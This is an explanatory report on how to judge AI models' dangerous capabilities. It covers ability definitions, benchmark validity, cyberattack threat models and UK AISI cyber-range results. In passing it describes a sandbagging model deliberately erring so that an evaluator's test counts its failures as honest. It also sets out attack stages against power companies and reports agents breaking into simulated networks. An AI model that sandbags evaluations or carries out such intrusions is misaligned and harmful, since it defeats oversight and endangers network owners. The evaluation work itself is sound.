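According to an old idea in philosophy, a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this idea to AI. On their account, a model is able to do X if there is some set of conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X when it tries. The account has four parts:

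1. Someone must fix what counts as doing X, by choosing the test cases and the rule for success. "Hacking" is too vague to test, but "getting the flag from this type of website" is not.
2. The model must succeed under some set of conditions, not under all of them. The conditions include the prompt, the tools and the way the software picks each word from the model's output. An expert on Ming vases doesn't lose his expertise when he walks into a dark room.
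3. The model must succeed reliably, across many cases. A program that prints words at random would eventually answer any question correctly, but nobody would credit it with knowing the subject.
4. Only attempts count. If the vase expert has memorised which vases in the test are forgeries, his perfect score is no evidence that he can detect a forgery.

Harding and Sharadin say that a language model tries to do X if being directed at X is the best explanation of its output. They do not claim that models have intentions. Their behavioural test is whether the output changes when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" It should give a different answer if the 23 becomes a 24, but the same answer if the evaluator writes "plus" instead of using the symbol. A model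 instructed to output 57 whatever the question will also get the original sum right, but it will still output 57 after the 23 has changed. Similarly, a hacking agent should change its attack if the evaluator moves the flaw from the login form to the search box, but not if the evaluator changes the page's colours.

The test is useful, but a dishonest model could pass it. A sandbagging model could, for example, always add one to the correct sum. Its answers would depend on the numbers and ignore the wording, so the test would count its deliberate errors as honest failures. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone cannot always show what a model is doing, and that researchers may have to examine the computation inside it.

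### One success in a hundred

By most standards of reliability, an agent that breaks into a test network in one run out of a hundred lacks the ability to do so. Harding and Sharadin note that the standard should depend on the ability, and that for some harmful abilities a single success may be cause for concern.

If an agent succeeds at an attack 1% of the time, an attacker who can retry without penalty has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts. Retrying matters even more when an attack has several hard steps. An agent with a 1% chance at each of three consecutive steps will complete all three once in a million tries on average. If it can retry each step separately and can tell when a step has worked, it will need about 300 tries on average.

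Testing can easily miss rare successes. If an agent succeeds in 1% of runs, an evaluator who runs it 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no success, and would need 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. METR reports in its evaluation protocol that success can vary a lot between runs, even with the same agent and prompt.

An average of 1% on a benchmark can also describe two different agents: one that solves every task once in a hundred tries, and one that solves one task in a hundred every time. Evaluators can distinguish them only by running the same task repeatedly. The second agent has a narrow but dependable ability. The first raises more concern about its successor, because more training may turn occasional successes into regular ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, separates tasks that a model has practically no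 chance of solving from tasks it solves reliably, and describes those in between as the frontier of the model's learning.

### Success with an expert's hint

In another case, the agent fails until an expert tells it where to look, and then completes the attack. Harding and Sharadin's account allows any prompt, including one with a hint, unless it lets the model succeed by repeating what the user has told it. A hint that contains the whole attack is therefore excluded, because the agent is only copying.

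Most hints fall between general advice and a full solution. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training. Success after a hint can suggest that an ability is latent, but only if the agent still had to do the hard part itself. One test is whether someone who did not know the answer could have given the same hint. Anyone can tell an agent to list every input field on a website and test each one, and an attacker could put that advice in every prompt, so success with it can be credited to the agent. A hint that names the flawed field requires knowing where the flaw is, so the agent's success is partly due to the expert who gave the hint.

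An agent that needs an expert's hint poses little threat by itself or in the hands of a novice, but it may make the expert much more dangerous. If the expert can supply the missing idea in ten minutes and the agent does the remaining two weeks of work, the expert can attack many more targets. If the same hint works on many targets, the agent no longer needs the expert once someone publishes it.

### Success with a better scaffold

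An agent may also fail with one scaffold and succeed with another built around the same model. Harding and Sharadin take a language model to be the mathematical function that its training produced, and they count everything around that function, including the tools and prompts, as part of the conditions. On this view, the model had the ability even when it failed with the first scaffold. They make an exception for very elaborate scaffolds, such as those that chain many model calls in complex ways, and suggest treating the model and scaffold together as a new model.

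The risk depends less on where the line falls between model and scaffold than on how easily someone could build a better scaffold. Under METR's protocol, evaluators consider whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the agent's score. If so, the original low score offers little reassurance, because users will make those improvements after release. Retraining raises a similar issue. Harding and Sharadin count a retrained model as a different model, but if very little retraining produces the ability, they take that as indirect evidence that the original already had it. They suggest that the computing power needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out. Developers have particular reason to measure this before publishing a model's parameters, because they can't withdraw them later.

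### Failure because the agent refuses

The conditional analysis handles refusal best. Training a model to refuse makes it try less often, but usually has little effect on how often it succeeds when it does try. Suppose an agent refuses 60 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 30 of the other 40. Its score is 30%, but it succeeded in 75% of its attempts, and an evaluator of ability should report the 75%. That figure may still overstate the agent's ability, because the tasks it refused may have been harder than the ones it attempted. If an agent attempts only two or three tasks, the evaluator can conclude very little.

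When a filter blocks harmful outputs, the model still attempts the task, but the user never sees the result. Harding and Sharadin compare this to packing a vase in bubble wrap. The vase is still fragile, although nobody can break it until someone unwraps it. If the filter were perfect, the product as a whole would lack the ability, but the model inside would still have it.

A well-known objection to the analysis is that refusal training could be so effective that no prompt would ever make the model try. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to say that it can. Similarly, someone with a severe phobia of spiders might easily pick one up if she tried, but be unable to try. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) shows that defining an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying runs into some of the same problems as the conditional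 version. To address the objection, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, which they measure by the probability the model assigns to outputs that would count as that action.

This objection matters more to philosophers than to a security team. Even a model that refused every harmful request would be safe only until a thief stole a copy and altered it to comply, so a developer worried about theft should measure what the model can do when it tries. When the risk comes from customers who can only send prompts, how often the model tries also matters.

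### Whose ability a test measures

A claim about a dangerous ability can concern a model, an agent built on it or a person using that agent, and it may be true of one but not another. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that cannot do so by itself. Conversely, an agent may be able to complete an attack alone, while a novice using it fails because they don't know what to ask for.

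Some thresholds in developers' policies concern what AI agents can do without people, and others concern what people can do with AI help. A test of agents is the natural evidence for the first kind, such as Anthropic's threshold for replacing its research staff. For the second kind, such as a threshold for helping novices create biological weapons, the most direct evidence is an uplift study, a controlled trial that compares what people achieve with and without AI help.

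METR's protocol covers agents that can carry out harmful tasks from beginning to end without humans being the bottleneck. A person may still start the agent, for example by stealing a model and giving it instructions, and the agent may hire or manipulate people along the way. METR says the protocol would not catch a model that helps design a new weapon through exceptional skill in one narrow science, or one whose advice greatly increases the number of people able to engineer a pandemic.

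Confusion about whose ability is being measured also affects comparisons between models. Percy Liang, whose group later made Cybench, built a testing framework called HELM with his colleagues. They gave every model the same prompts, partly because they regarded prompts as the user's behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply that this confuses what a model can do with what a user can do with it. Models respond to prompts differently, so comparing their abilities fairly may require a different prompt for each. Identical prompts are better for finding out what an ordinary user will get.

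### Skill and test-taking

An agent has a skill only if it can use it on new tasks and despite mundane obstacles, and a high score on a particular test may not show this. METR wants its tasks, taken together, to measure the "ability to do things in the world and achieve goals". It warns that doing well on an International Mathematics Olympiad paper may not indicate real-world abilities, and prefers tasks like fixing a stubborn bug from someone's personal programming project. An olympiad problem is fully specified, but to fix the bug, an agent may have to get the program running, work out what its owner intended and notice when a promising repair has made something else worse.

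METR prefers tasks whose solutions an agent is unlikely to have seen before. For example, it would rather ask for an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for an obscure new language than for Python, because the Python interpreter's code is public and models have probably trained on it. METR also wants the tasks to be difficult for different reasons. If every task required web browsing, a small improvement in that one skill could raise the score sharply.

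Models have long scored well on tests without having the skill being tested. BERT, an early language model from Google, did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that its scores could largely be explained by three simple rules, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did much worse on new examples where the rules gave the wrong answer.

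Memorised answers can still be dangerous. Harding and Sharadin observe that an auctioneer could sensibly employ the man who memorised the vases if he only had to judge vases he had seen before. Similarly, an agent that has memorised published attacks may be unable to find a new flaw, but it can still break into computers whose owners haven't installed the fixes. Its score would not be good evidence that it could break into a well-maintained system.

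### Is there one general ability?

METR's phrase is singular, which suggests that agents have one general ability to achieve goals. A sceptic could argue that they have only many separate skills, which companies happen to have improved at the same time. If so, a high average score on programming tasks is little evidence of how well an agent can do something different, such as deceive an overseer.

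Psychologists have argued about a similar question since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, influenced all the scores. Researchers now apply his methods to AI models' benchmark scores. They look for the weighted average of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If it accounts for nearly all of the variation, the scores behave as if they had a single source.

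A single general factor explains much of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with 40–60% for people on mental tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used a public leaderboard that includes tests of paid professional work and tool use, and found 79% across the 96 cases with complete scores, counting the same model at different effort settings as separate cases.

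These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because a large first component mostly reflects the fact that models good at one benchmark are good at the rest. If every pair among *K* benchmarks had the same correlation *r*, the first component's share would be *r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*. The average correlation among Zhu's twelve benchmarks is 0.79, which gives 81%, very close to what Zhu found.

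The correlation also doesn't establish what causes it. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a summary of scores from *g* as a single capacity that produces them. If writing code and recalling medical facts relied on completely separate parts of a model, and companies improved both parts with every release, scores on the two would still rise together, and a study of several years' models would find a strong general factor. Krakauer lists other possible causes, including training data that the models share and developers' efforts to do well on known benchmarks.

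Two analyses tried to remove such influences. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concluded that the dominant factor on another leaderboard was probably a stand-in for model size. Zhu reports that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. Developers rarely publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. In a three-factor model, the main factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true fall could be zero. Newer models also reflect real progress, so adjusting for release date may remove some of the ability it is meant to isolate.

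Krakauer suggests that the general factor weakened when models specialised in reasoning arrived in late 2024, with its share falling from 92% in 2023–2024 to 64%. But the 64% comes from only four models, too few to support the conclusion.

The better evidence against a single ability comes from a test in which Zhu hid each professional benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. The models' average score explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This small advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. Other researchers have extracted three or eight factors from their own data, depending partly on their rule for when to stop extracting factors.

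The sceptic is probably right that a general factor need not be a single mechanism, but scores in one area can still help predict scores in another. A broad measure like METR's is a reasonable but rough first estimate of an agent's abilities. Predictions from the average in Zhu's study typically missed by about half a standard deviation, and neither Zhu nor Krakauer tested abilities such as deceiving an overseer.

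Factor analysis works on the differences between models, so a task that every model fails contributes nothing to the result. This matters a lot for catastrophic risk, because an attack may require a step that no current model can do. A general score could rise for years without showing how close models are to managing that step, so evaluators have to test the step itself.

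## Linking test tasks to catastrophic harm

To know which step to test, evaluators need a threat model, which describes the chain of steps that leads to a harm. A bottleneck task is a difficult step in that chain without which the harm cannot happen. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to design a test from a threat, using examples from hacking. The paper is from Pattern Labs, an AI security company now called Irregular.

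### From a threat to a threshold

Gekker and colleagues start with the decision that the test results will inform. In their main example, someone must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system after experts have interpreted the results. The worry is that software developers with no security training who work at places like power stations could use the system to attack their employer. The example covers only one country and the coming year, so if that country has no nuclear plants, there is no need to test for an attack on one.

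These choices also determine which abilities to test. The developers can already program and know their employer's systems, so testing programming or scouting the target from outside would not be useful. They lack the skill to move from one computer to the next inside a network while still running malicious code. One possible threshold is therefore an AI system that can write code that does this and that standard security products are unlikely to detect.

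The bottlenecks depend on the attacker. In the invented case below, a criminal group with plenty of money but few experts wants to use an AI agent to cut off power to several regions at once.

| Stage | What the group must do | Difficulty for the group without AI | Useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Learn which systems each company exposes | Low, since much of this is public | None needed |
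| Entry | Get onto one computer in each company | Moderate, but the group can buy stolen passwords | Finding a way in when no passwords are for sale |
| Spread | Move from that computer to more important ones | High | A simulated network of many computers |
| Control | Reach and operate the industrial equipment | Very high | A simulated industrial site |
| Concealment | Avoid alerting defenders throughout | Very high | A network with active defenders |
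| Repetition | Do all this at many companies before the others react | Very high, since experts are scarce | Time and cost of each successful run |

Entry is hard, but this group could still cause harm with an agent that failed at it, because the group could buy its way in. A step is a bottleneck only if every practical route to the harm passes through it. Repetition is a separate case because it adds no new technical problem. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing bottlenecks, the most difficult parts of the work, and abilities that let an attacker operate on a much larger scale.

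An average score across the steps of an attack can hide a bottleneck. Suppose an attack has six steps, and an agent has a 90% chance of success at each of five steps and a 1% chance at the other. If it gets one try at each step and the steps are independent, it completes the attack 0.6% of the time (0.9⁵ × 0.01), although its average score is 75%. If its developer raises its success at the five easier steps to 100%, its average rises to about 83% and its chance of completing the attack to 1%. If the developer instead raises its success at the hard step to 50%, its average is again about 83%, but it completes the attack 30% of the time.

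Gekker and colleagues want a threshold that is easy to measure, clearly tied to the threat, and precise enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. They would much rather have experts argue about the threshold while designing the test than after seeing the score. The right threshold depends on the threat. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* points out that solving 5% of the tasks may or may not be dangerous. It could be plenty for a group that can attack a hundred companies and needs to succeed at only a few, but far too little for one that must stay hidden at every company until the last moment.

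### What a pass or a fail tells evaluators

Call an agent dangerous if it really could complete the attack in the threat model. Passing a test is evidence of danger only to the extent that dangerous agents pass more often than harmless ones. Bayes' rule says how much the evidence should change the probability:

P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(pass)

P(pass) is the overall chance of a pass, counting dangerous and harmless agents together. In an example with invented numbers, evaluators think before testing that an agent has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Among 1,000 such agents, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless.

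A precursor test measures a skill that the attack requires but that many harmless agents also have. Short hacking puzzles like those in Cybench are an example. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are dangerous, and the test is passed by 95% of the dangerous agents and 60% of the harmless ones. Then 95 dangerous and 540 harmless agents pass, so an agent that passes has a 15% chance of being dangerous. Of the 365 agents that fail, only 5 are dangerous, or 1.4%.

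In an end-to-end test, the agent has to carry out the whole attack under realistic conditions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are dangerous, and 50% of the dangerous agents and 2% of the harmless ones pass. Then 50 of the 68 agents that pass are dangerous, as are 50 of the 932 that fail.

| Test | Dangerous agents that pass | Harmless agents that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
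|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor | 95% | 60% | 15% | 1.4% |
| End-to-end | 50% | 2% | 74% | 5.4% |

Dangerous agents rarely fail the precursor test, so failing it is good evidence that an agent is harmless. Passing the end-to-end test is good evidence of danger, because harmless agents rarely pass it. An agent may also pass the precursor test but fail the end-to-end test. If every agent that can pass the end-to-end test would also pass the precursor, an agent with this mixed result has a 7.9% chance of being dangerous, and the evaluators have paid for both tests but learned little.

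Whether 1.4% is low enough depends on the decision. Under the hypothetical burdens used earlier to compare responses, extra safeguards were worthwhile above a 1% chance of danger, and a halt was worthwhile above 10%. If a model failed the precursor test, its 1.4% chance of danger would be too low to justify a halt but slightly too high to remove the safeguards.

Evaluators don't have a thousand agents already sorted into dangerous and harmless, so they have to argue for the pass rates from how they built and ran the test. To show that dangerous agents would rarely fail, METR has someone read the records of unsuccessful runs and check that a broken task or faulty scaffold didn't cause the failure. Irregular recommends looking for easier solutions than the intended one, to show that harmless agents would rarely pass. This second check matters a great deal for ruling in danger, because if 10%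 of harmless agents could pass the end-to-end test, instead of 2%, a pass would mean only a 36% chance of danger.

People also start with different estimates of how likely an agent is to be dangerous. After seeing the agent pass the same end-to-end test, someone who began at 1% should move to 20%, and someone who began at 50% should move to 96%. Both have learned a lot, but they still disagree about whether the agent is probably dangerous.

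### Specific dangers or general ability

Coefficient Giving prefers specific tests, and ranks tests of the main bottlenecks in hacking first, ahead of tests of hacking in general. The reasoning above supports this preference when the aim is to rule danger in. Plenty of harmless agents write good code, so a high programming score, like a pass on the precursor test, is weak evidence of danger. A high score on a benchmark should also require the agent to work out for itself which subtasks are necessary and how they depend on each other. Benchmark builders should then compare the result with what specific kinds of attackers can do.

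METR's protocol starts from uncertainty about how autonomous agents could cause harm, how the world would respond, and which abilities various activities require. METR expects people to discover new risks and unexpected bottlenecks once they can study a new generation of models.

Small risks also add up, which supports METR's doubt that anyone can establish safety by ruling out dangers one at a time. If evaluators list 20 independent threats and bring the probability of each down to 1.4%, the chance that at least one is real is still about 25%. Real threats are not independent, because many of them require the same skills, such as running a long project and recovering from mistakes. That is a reason to test the shared skills, since an agent that lacks them will be unable to carry out many of the threats, including some that nobody listed.

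METR argues that this works well for autonomous agents in particular. If an agent can do routine computer tasks only 10% of the time, it is extremely unlikely to succeed at anything that requires dozens of them in a row. METR also expects the first dangerous autonomous models to be fairly general, at least at computer work, so it accepts that its tests would miss models with one narrow dangerous skill.

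In practice, the two organisations' approaches have partly converged. Coefficient Giving includes a fairly general ability, adapting quickly to unfamiliar opponents, in its list of dangerous abilities, and treats skill at AI research as an early sign of skill at research in biology or weapons development. METR would like to replace its single score with separate levels for abilities such as social engineering and software development.

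As AI agents have improved, tests for specific threats have become more useful relative to general tests. A general test is most useful while agents are failing it, because each failure is evidence that a range of threats is less likely. Once agents pass, a higher score gives little evidence about which threats have become real, so evaluators have to test for the ones they can name. Neither kind of test now works well for threats nobody has thought of.

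### Attacks on simulated networks

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* distinguishes single steps of an attack from complete operations, which can take an expert weeks or months, and recommends testing both. UK AISI tests complete operations on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a multi-step attack.

UK AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company with about 20 computers on four connected networks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts with access to the network but no passwords, and has to reach a protected database and steal its contents. The attack has 32 steps, which the scoring groups into nine milestones to give partial credit, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. This range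 mainly tests the spread stage in the table of the invented electricity attack.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step cyber test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of UK AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent would need to get through each one about 96% of the time, including any retries, to finish 30% of its runs.

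Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished 2 of 10 attempts in its first reported test. By May it had finished 3 of 10, and a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between three and six could easily be luck. A more telling result is that the newer Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office computers, so its failure didn't show whether it could operate the industrial equipment.

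| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Reported (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | December |
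| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December |

The Last Ones has no active defenders, and an agent pays no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access. For that threat, the result shows that the model is dangerous. For an attack on a well-defended power company, The Last Ones is closer to a precursor test, because an agent that real defenders would catch within minutes can still pass.

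UK AISI tested two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the range in the summer, and neither finished it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the better one, GLM-5.2, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. UK AISI could not tell whether such agents stall because one step is too hard or because they lose track of a long operation. The distinction matters for forecasting because a better scaffold might fix the second problem more easily than the first. A full-length run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, the cost of repeated attempts would not be a major obstacle once an agent could do the remaining steps.

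### A harder network without a planted route

Zero Energy, whose results UK AISI published on December 1, is meant to be much closer to a well-run company. It simulates a firm doing sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for office work, management and research. The builders planted no route through it, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The agent had to gain administrative control of the research zone. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

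Two OpenAI models solved UK AISI's hardened cyber range in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with one further run lost to an infrastructure fault (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The agents formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

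Leaving out a planned route makes the test more realistic, but it conflicts with Irregular's advice that a task should have a known solution and, ideally, no easier one. Without a known solution, nobody can say in advance how hard the task is. This may partly explain UK AISI's wrong prediction, as may a mistake in the network's configuration that let the agents reach protected systems from the start, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. Because every run contained this mistake, more runs could not show how the agents would do without it. Twelve successes in twelve runs would normally be strong evidence of a success rate above 75%. UK AISI plans to fix the mistake and to test agents from two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside.

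The range had automated security software on its computers, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack, and one of Windows' built-in protections was switched off for technical reasons. UK AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so ordinary customers would not get the same help. For the invented electricity attack, Zero Energy is strong evidence that an agent can manage the spread stage even in a hardened network, and cheaply enough to repeat. It provides little evidence about entry or control of industrial equipment, and almost none about concealment from a competent security team.

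The UK's National Cyber Security Centre interpreted the result similarly. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said it did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also expected open-weight models with comparable abilities during 2027. The same score can therefore show a danger to ordinary companies without settling whether the best-defended ones are at risk.

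Zero Energy also exposes a weakness in threat modelling. A list of necessary steps is based on the routes that human experts know about. If agents find routes that a network's designers did not see, they may be able to bypass a step that experts consider a bottleneck. An agent's failure on a test of that step is then less reassuring than it looks, so evaluators have reason to run some open-ended tests in which the agent can choose its own method.

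### Flaws in real software

In a simulated network, the evaluator decides how the computers are set up. Benchmarks such as BountyBench and CyberGym instead use flaws from real software, so there is no doubt that programmers make such mistakes. It can still be unclear which ability the agent used.

Gekker and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a task in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain hidden information. If the flaw was in the model's training data, the agent may remember the attack. If it was not, the agent may still find a description online, so the test measures the use of known flaws rather than the discovery of new ones. Evaluators can disconnect the agent from the internet, but this makes the test less realistic because real attackers have internet access.

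How bad this is depends on the threat model. If the targets are slow to install updates, an attacker can succeed with known flaws, so the agent should have internet access during the test. If the targets are well maintained, the hard part is finding a new flaw, and the best test is one that nobody has published. Such flaws are scarce, and an evaluator who finds one has a duty to get it fixed, after which it is no longer secret.

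Some benchmarks avoid the ambiguity by testing only half of the work. ExploitBench gives the agent a flaw and measures whether it can develop a complete attack from it. The UK and US government institutes used it in July 2026 to compare the open-weight model Kimi K3 with other models (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A high score on such a test cannot show that a model meets a threshold like OpenAI's Critical level, which requires the model to find the flaws too. A low score is more informative, provided the evaluators tried hard to get a good result, because an agent that cannot use a flaw it is given gains little from finding one.

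### From scores to estimates of risk

Passing or failing a test task changes the probability that an agent is dangerous. People deciding how much to spend on safeguards also want to know how likely a catastrophe is. METR's 2024 protocol was an early attempt to connect test results to that likelihood. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from a few minutes to more than a week of working time, and averages the agent's success rate at each level. The sum of these averages, *L*, gives a score in hours, *H* = 4^*L* ÷ 60. For example, an agent with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and zero on the rest, has an *L* of 3.34 and a score of 1.7 hours.

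To turn the score into a rule, a developer has to choose an acceptable probability of catastrophe, estimate how likely an agent with a given score is to cause one, and allow for later improvements to the agent. METR was willing to give an estimate for only one threshold. It thought a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in effective training compute. Agents that can finish a 20-hour attack on a simulated network almost certainly score well above one hour, where METR had no estimate it felt able to defend.

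Many benchmarks do not try to link their test tasks to catastrophic harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. The probability of harm also depends on how often the tested situation arises. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 98% of test requests about self-harm and 95% of hateful ones. Yu and colleagues weighted these results by how common such requests are in real conversations, and estimated about 1 harmful response per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate.

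The same correction can matter even more for hacking. In an expert-elicitation model of cyber risk, specialists estimate quantities that no benchmark measures, such as how many groups would attempt an attack and how much damage a successful one would do. Researchers then multiply these estimates by the chance of success. Suppose 100 groups each attempt one attack a year and 1% succeed, causing one disaster. If an agent triples the success rate, there will be three disasters. If it instead lets 1,000 more groups try at the same success rate, there will be eleven. A benchmark that measures only success rates would miss this second, larger increase. Multiplying the estimates also magnifies disagreement. If one specialist's estimates of five quantities are each three times another's, their estimates of the risk will differ by a factor of 243.

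In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on a different threat, the automation of AI research. They asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in general, how hypothetical test results would change their forecasts. The main question was whether AI progress would speed up at least threefold. The survey defined this as "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

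Without any test result, the specialists' median forecast was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. If agents outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%. The gap nearly disappears because the superforecasters moved toward the specialists. Treated as one person's beliefs, the superforecasters' two medians imply that this result is about 2.5 times as likely if the acceleration is coming as if it isn't. In the invented example, a dangerous agent was 25 times as likely as other agents to pass the end-to-end test, and 1.6 times as likely to pass the precursor test. So the forecasters treated even month-long research projects as close to a precursor test.

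Both the specialists and the superforecasters thought they would learn very little from AI beating humans on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, since many of them already expected it to happen by 2027. This fits Bayes' rule, since a result that people expect whether or not the danger is real should hardly change their minds. They disagreed more about what it would mean if a panel of experts agreed that AI can replace human researchers. The specialists thought this would make a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

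The specialists and superforecasters agreed least about harm. The survey covered four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts when told to assume a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but the gap did not close. The written explanations are more useful than the exact medians, which deserve little weight because there were few participants and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude. The specialists generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had become as capable as people in every area, and they expected huge changes to follow. The superforecasters pointed to technical and physical barriers and to human intervention. A benchmark of AI research ability measures none of those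 obstacles, so even with a perfect one, the two groups would probably still disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe.

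## Whether a benchmark measures what it claims to measure

Evaluators can turn a pass or a fail into a probability of danger only if they know roughly how often dangerous and harmless agents pass. A fault in the benchmark can distort both rates, for example if the scoring program accepts unfinished work or a task is impossible. A benchmark can also run exactly as its builders intended and still measure a different ability from the one in its title. Such a benchmark lacks construct validity, the first of the properties that Open Philanthropy asked for in 2023.

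### An idea from psychological testing

Psychologists often test for things they cannot observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call these constructs, meaning attributes that people are assumed to have and that their test performance is assumed to reflect. Their main example is anxiety. Suppose scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. But if a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also hate to fail. The psychologist then needs more evidence. Ambition becomes a poor explanation if high scorers also think less clearly after an electric shock and seem tense to their friends, and if the scores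 are almost unrelated to career aims.

Claims about AI agents work the same way. When an agent has solved 60% of a set of hacking tasks, saying that it is good at hacking goes beyond the result and makes a claim about a construct, the ability that the tasks are meant to measure. A critic can dispute that claim by suggesting that the agent remembered published solutions or that the scoring was lenient.

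Construct validity is easy to confuse with three other properties of a test:

- **Reliability** is consistency. If an agent scores 41% on a hacking benchmark one day and 42% the next, the score is reliable. It would be equally reliable if a bug made the scoring program reject the same correct attacks on both days.
- **Content validity** means that the tasks are a fair sample of the tasks the evaluator cares about. A benchmark of attacks on company websites lacks it if 45 of its 50 tasks involve login forms.
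- **Criterion validity** means that the score predicts some separate outcome, such as how many flaws the agent finds when companies let it test their real systems. The tasks need not look anything like that work. As Cronbach and Meehl put it, an employer doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but a test with blocks may still pick out good workers.

Construct validity matters most when no single outcome or set of tasks would settle what a score means, as with the ability to evade human oversight. Evaluators can't list every way to evade oversight, and they have no agreed real-world result to compare scores with, so they have to combine several kinds of evidence.

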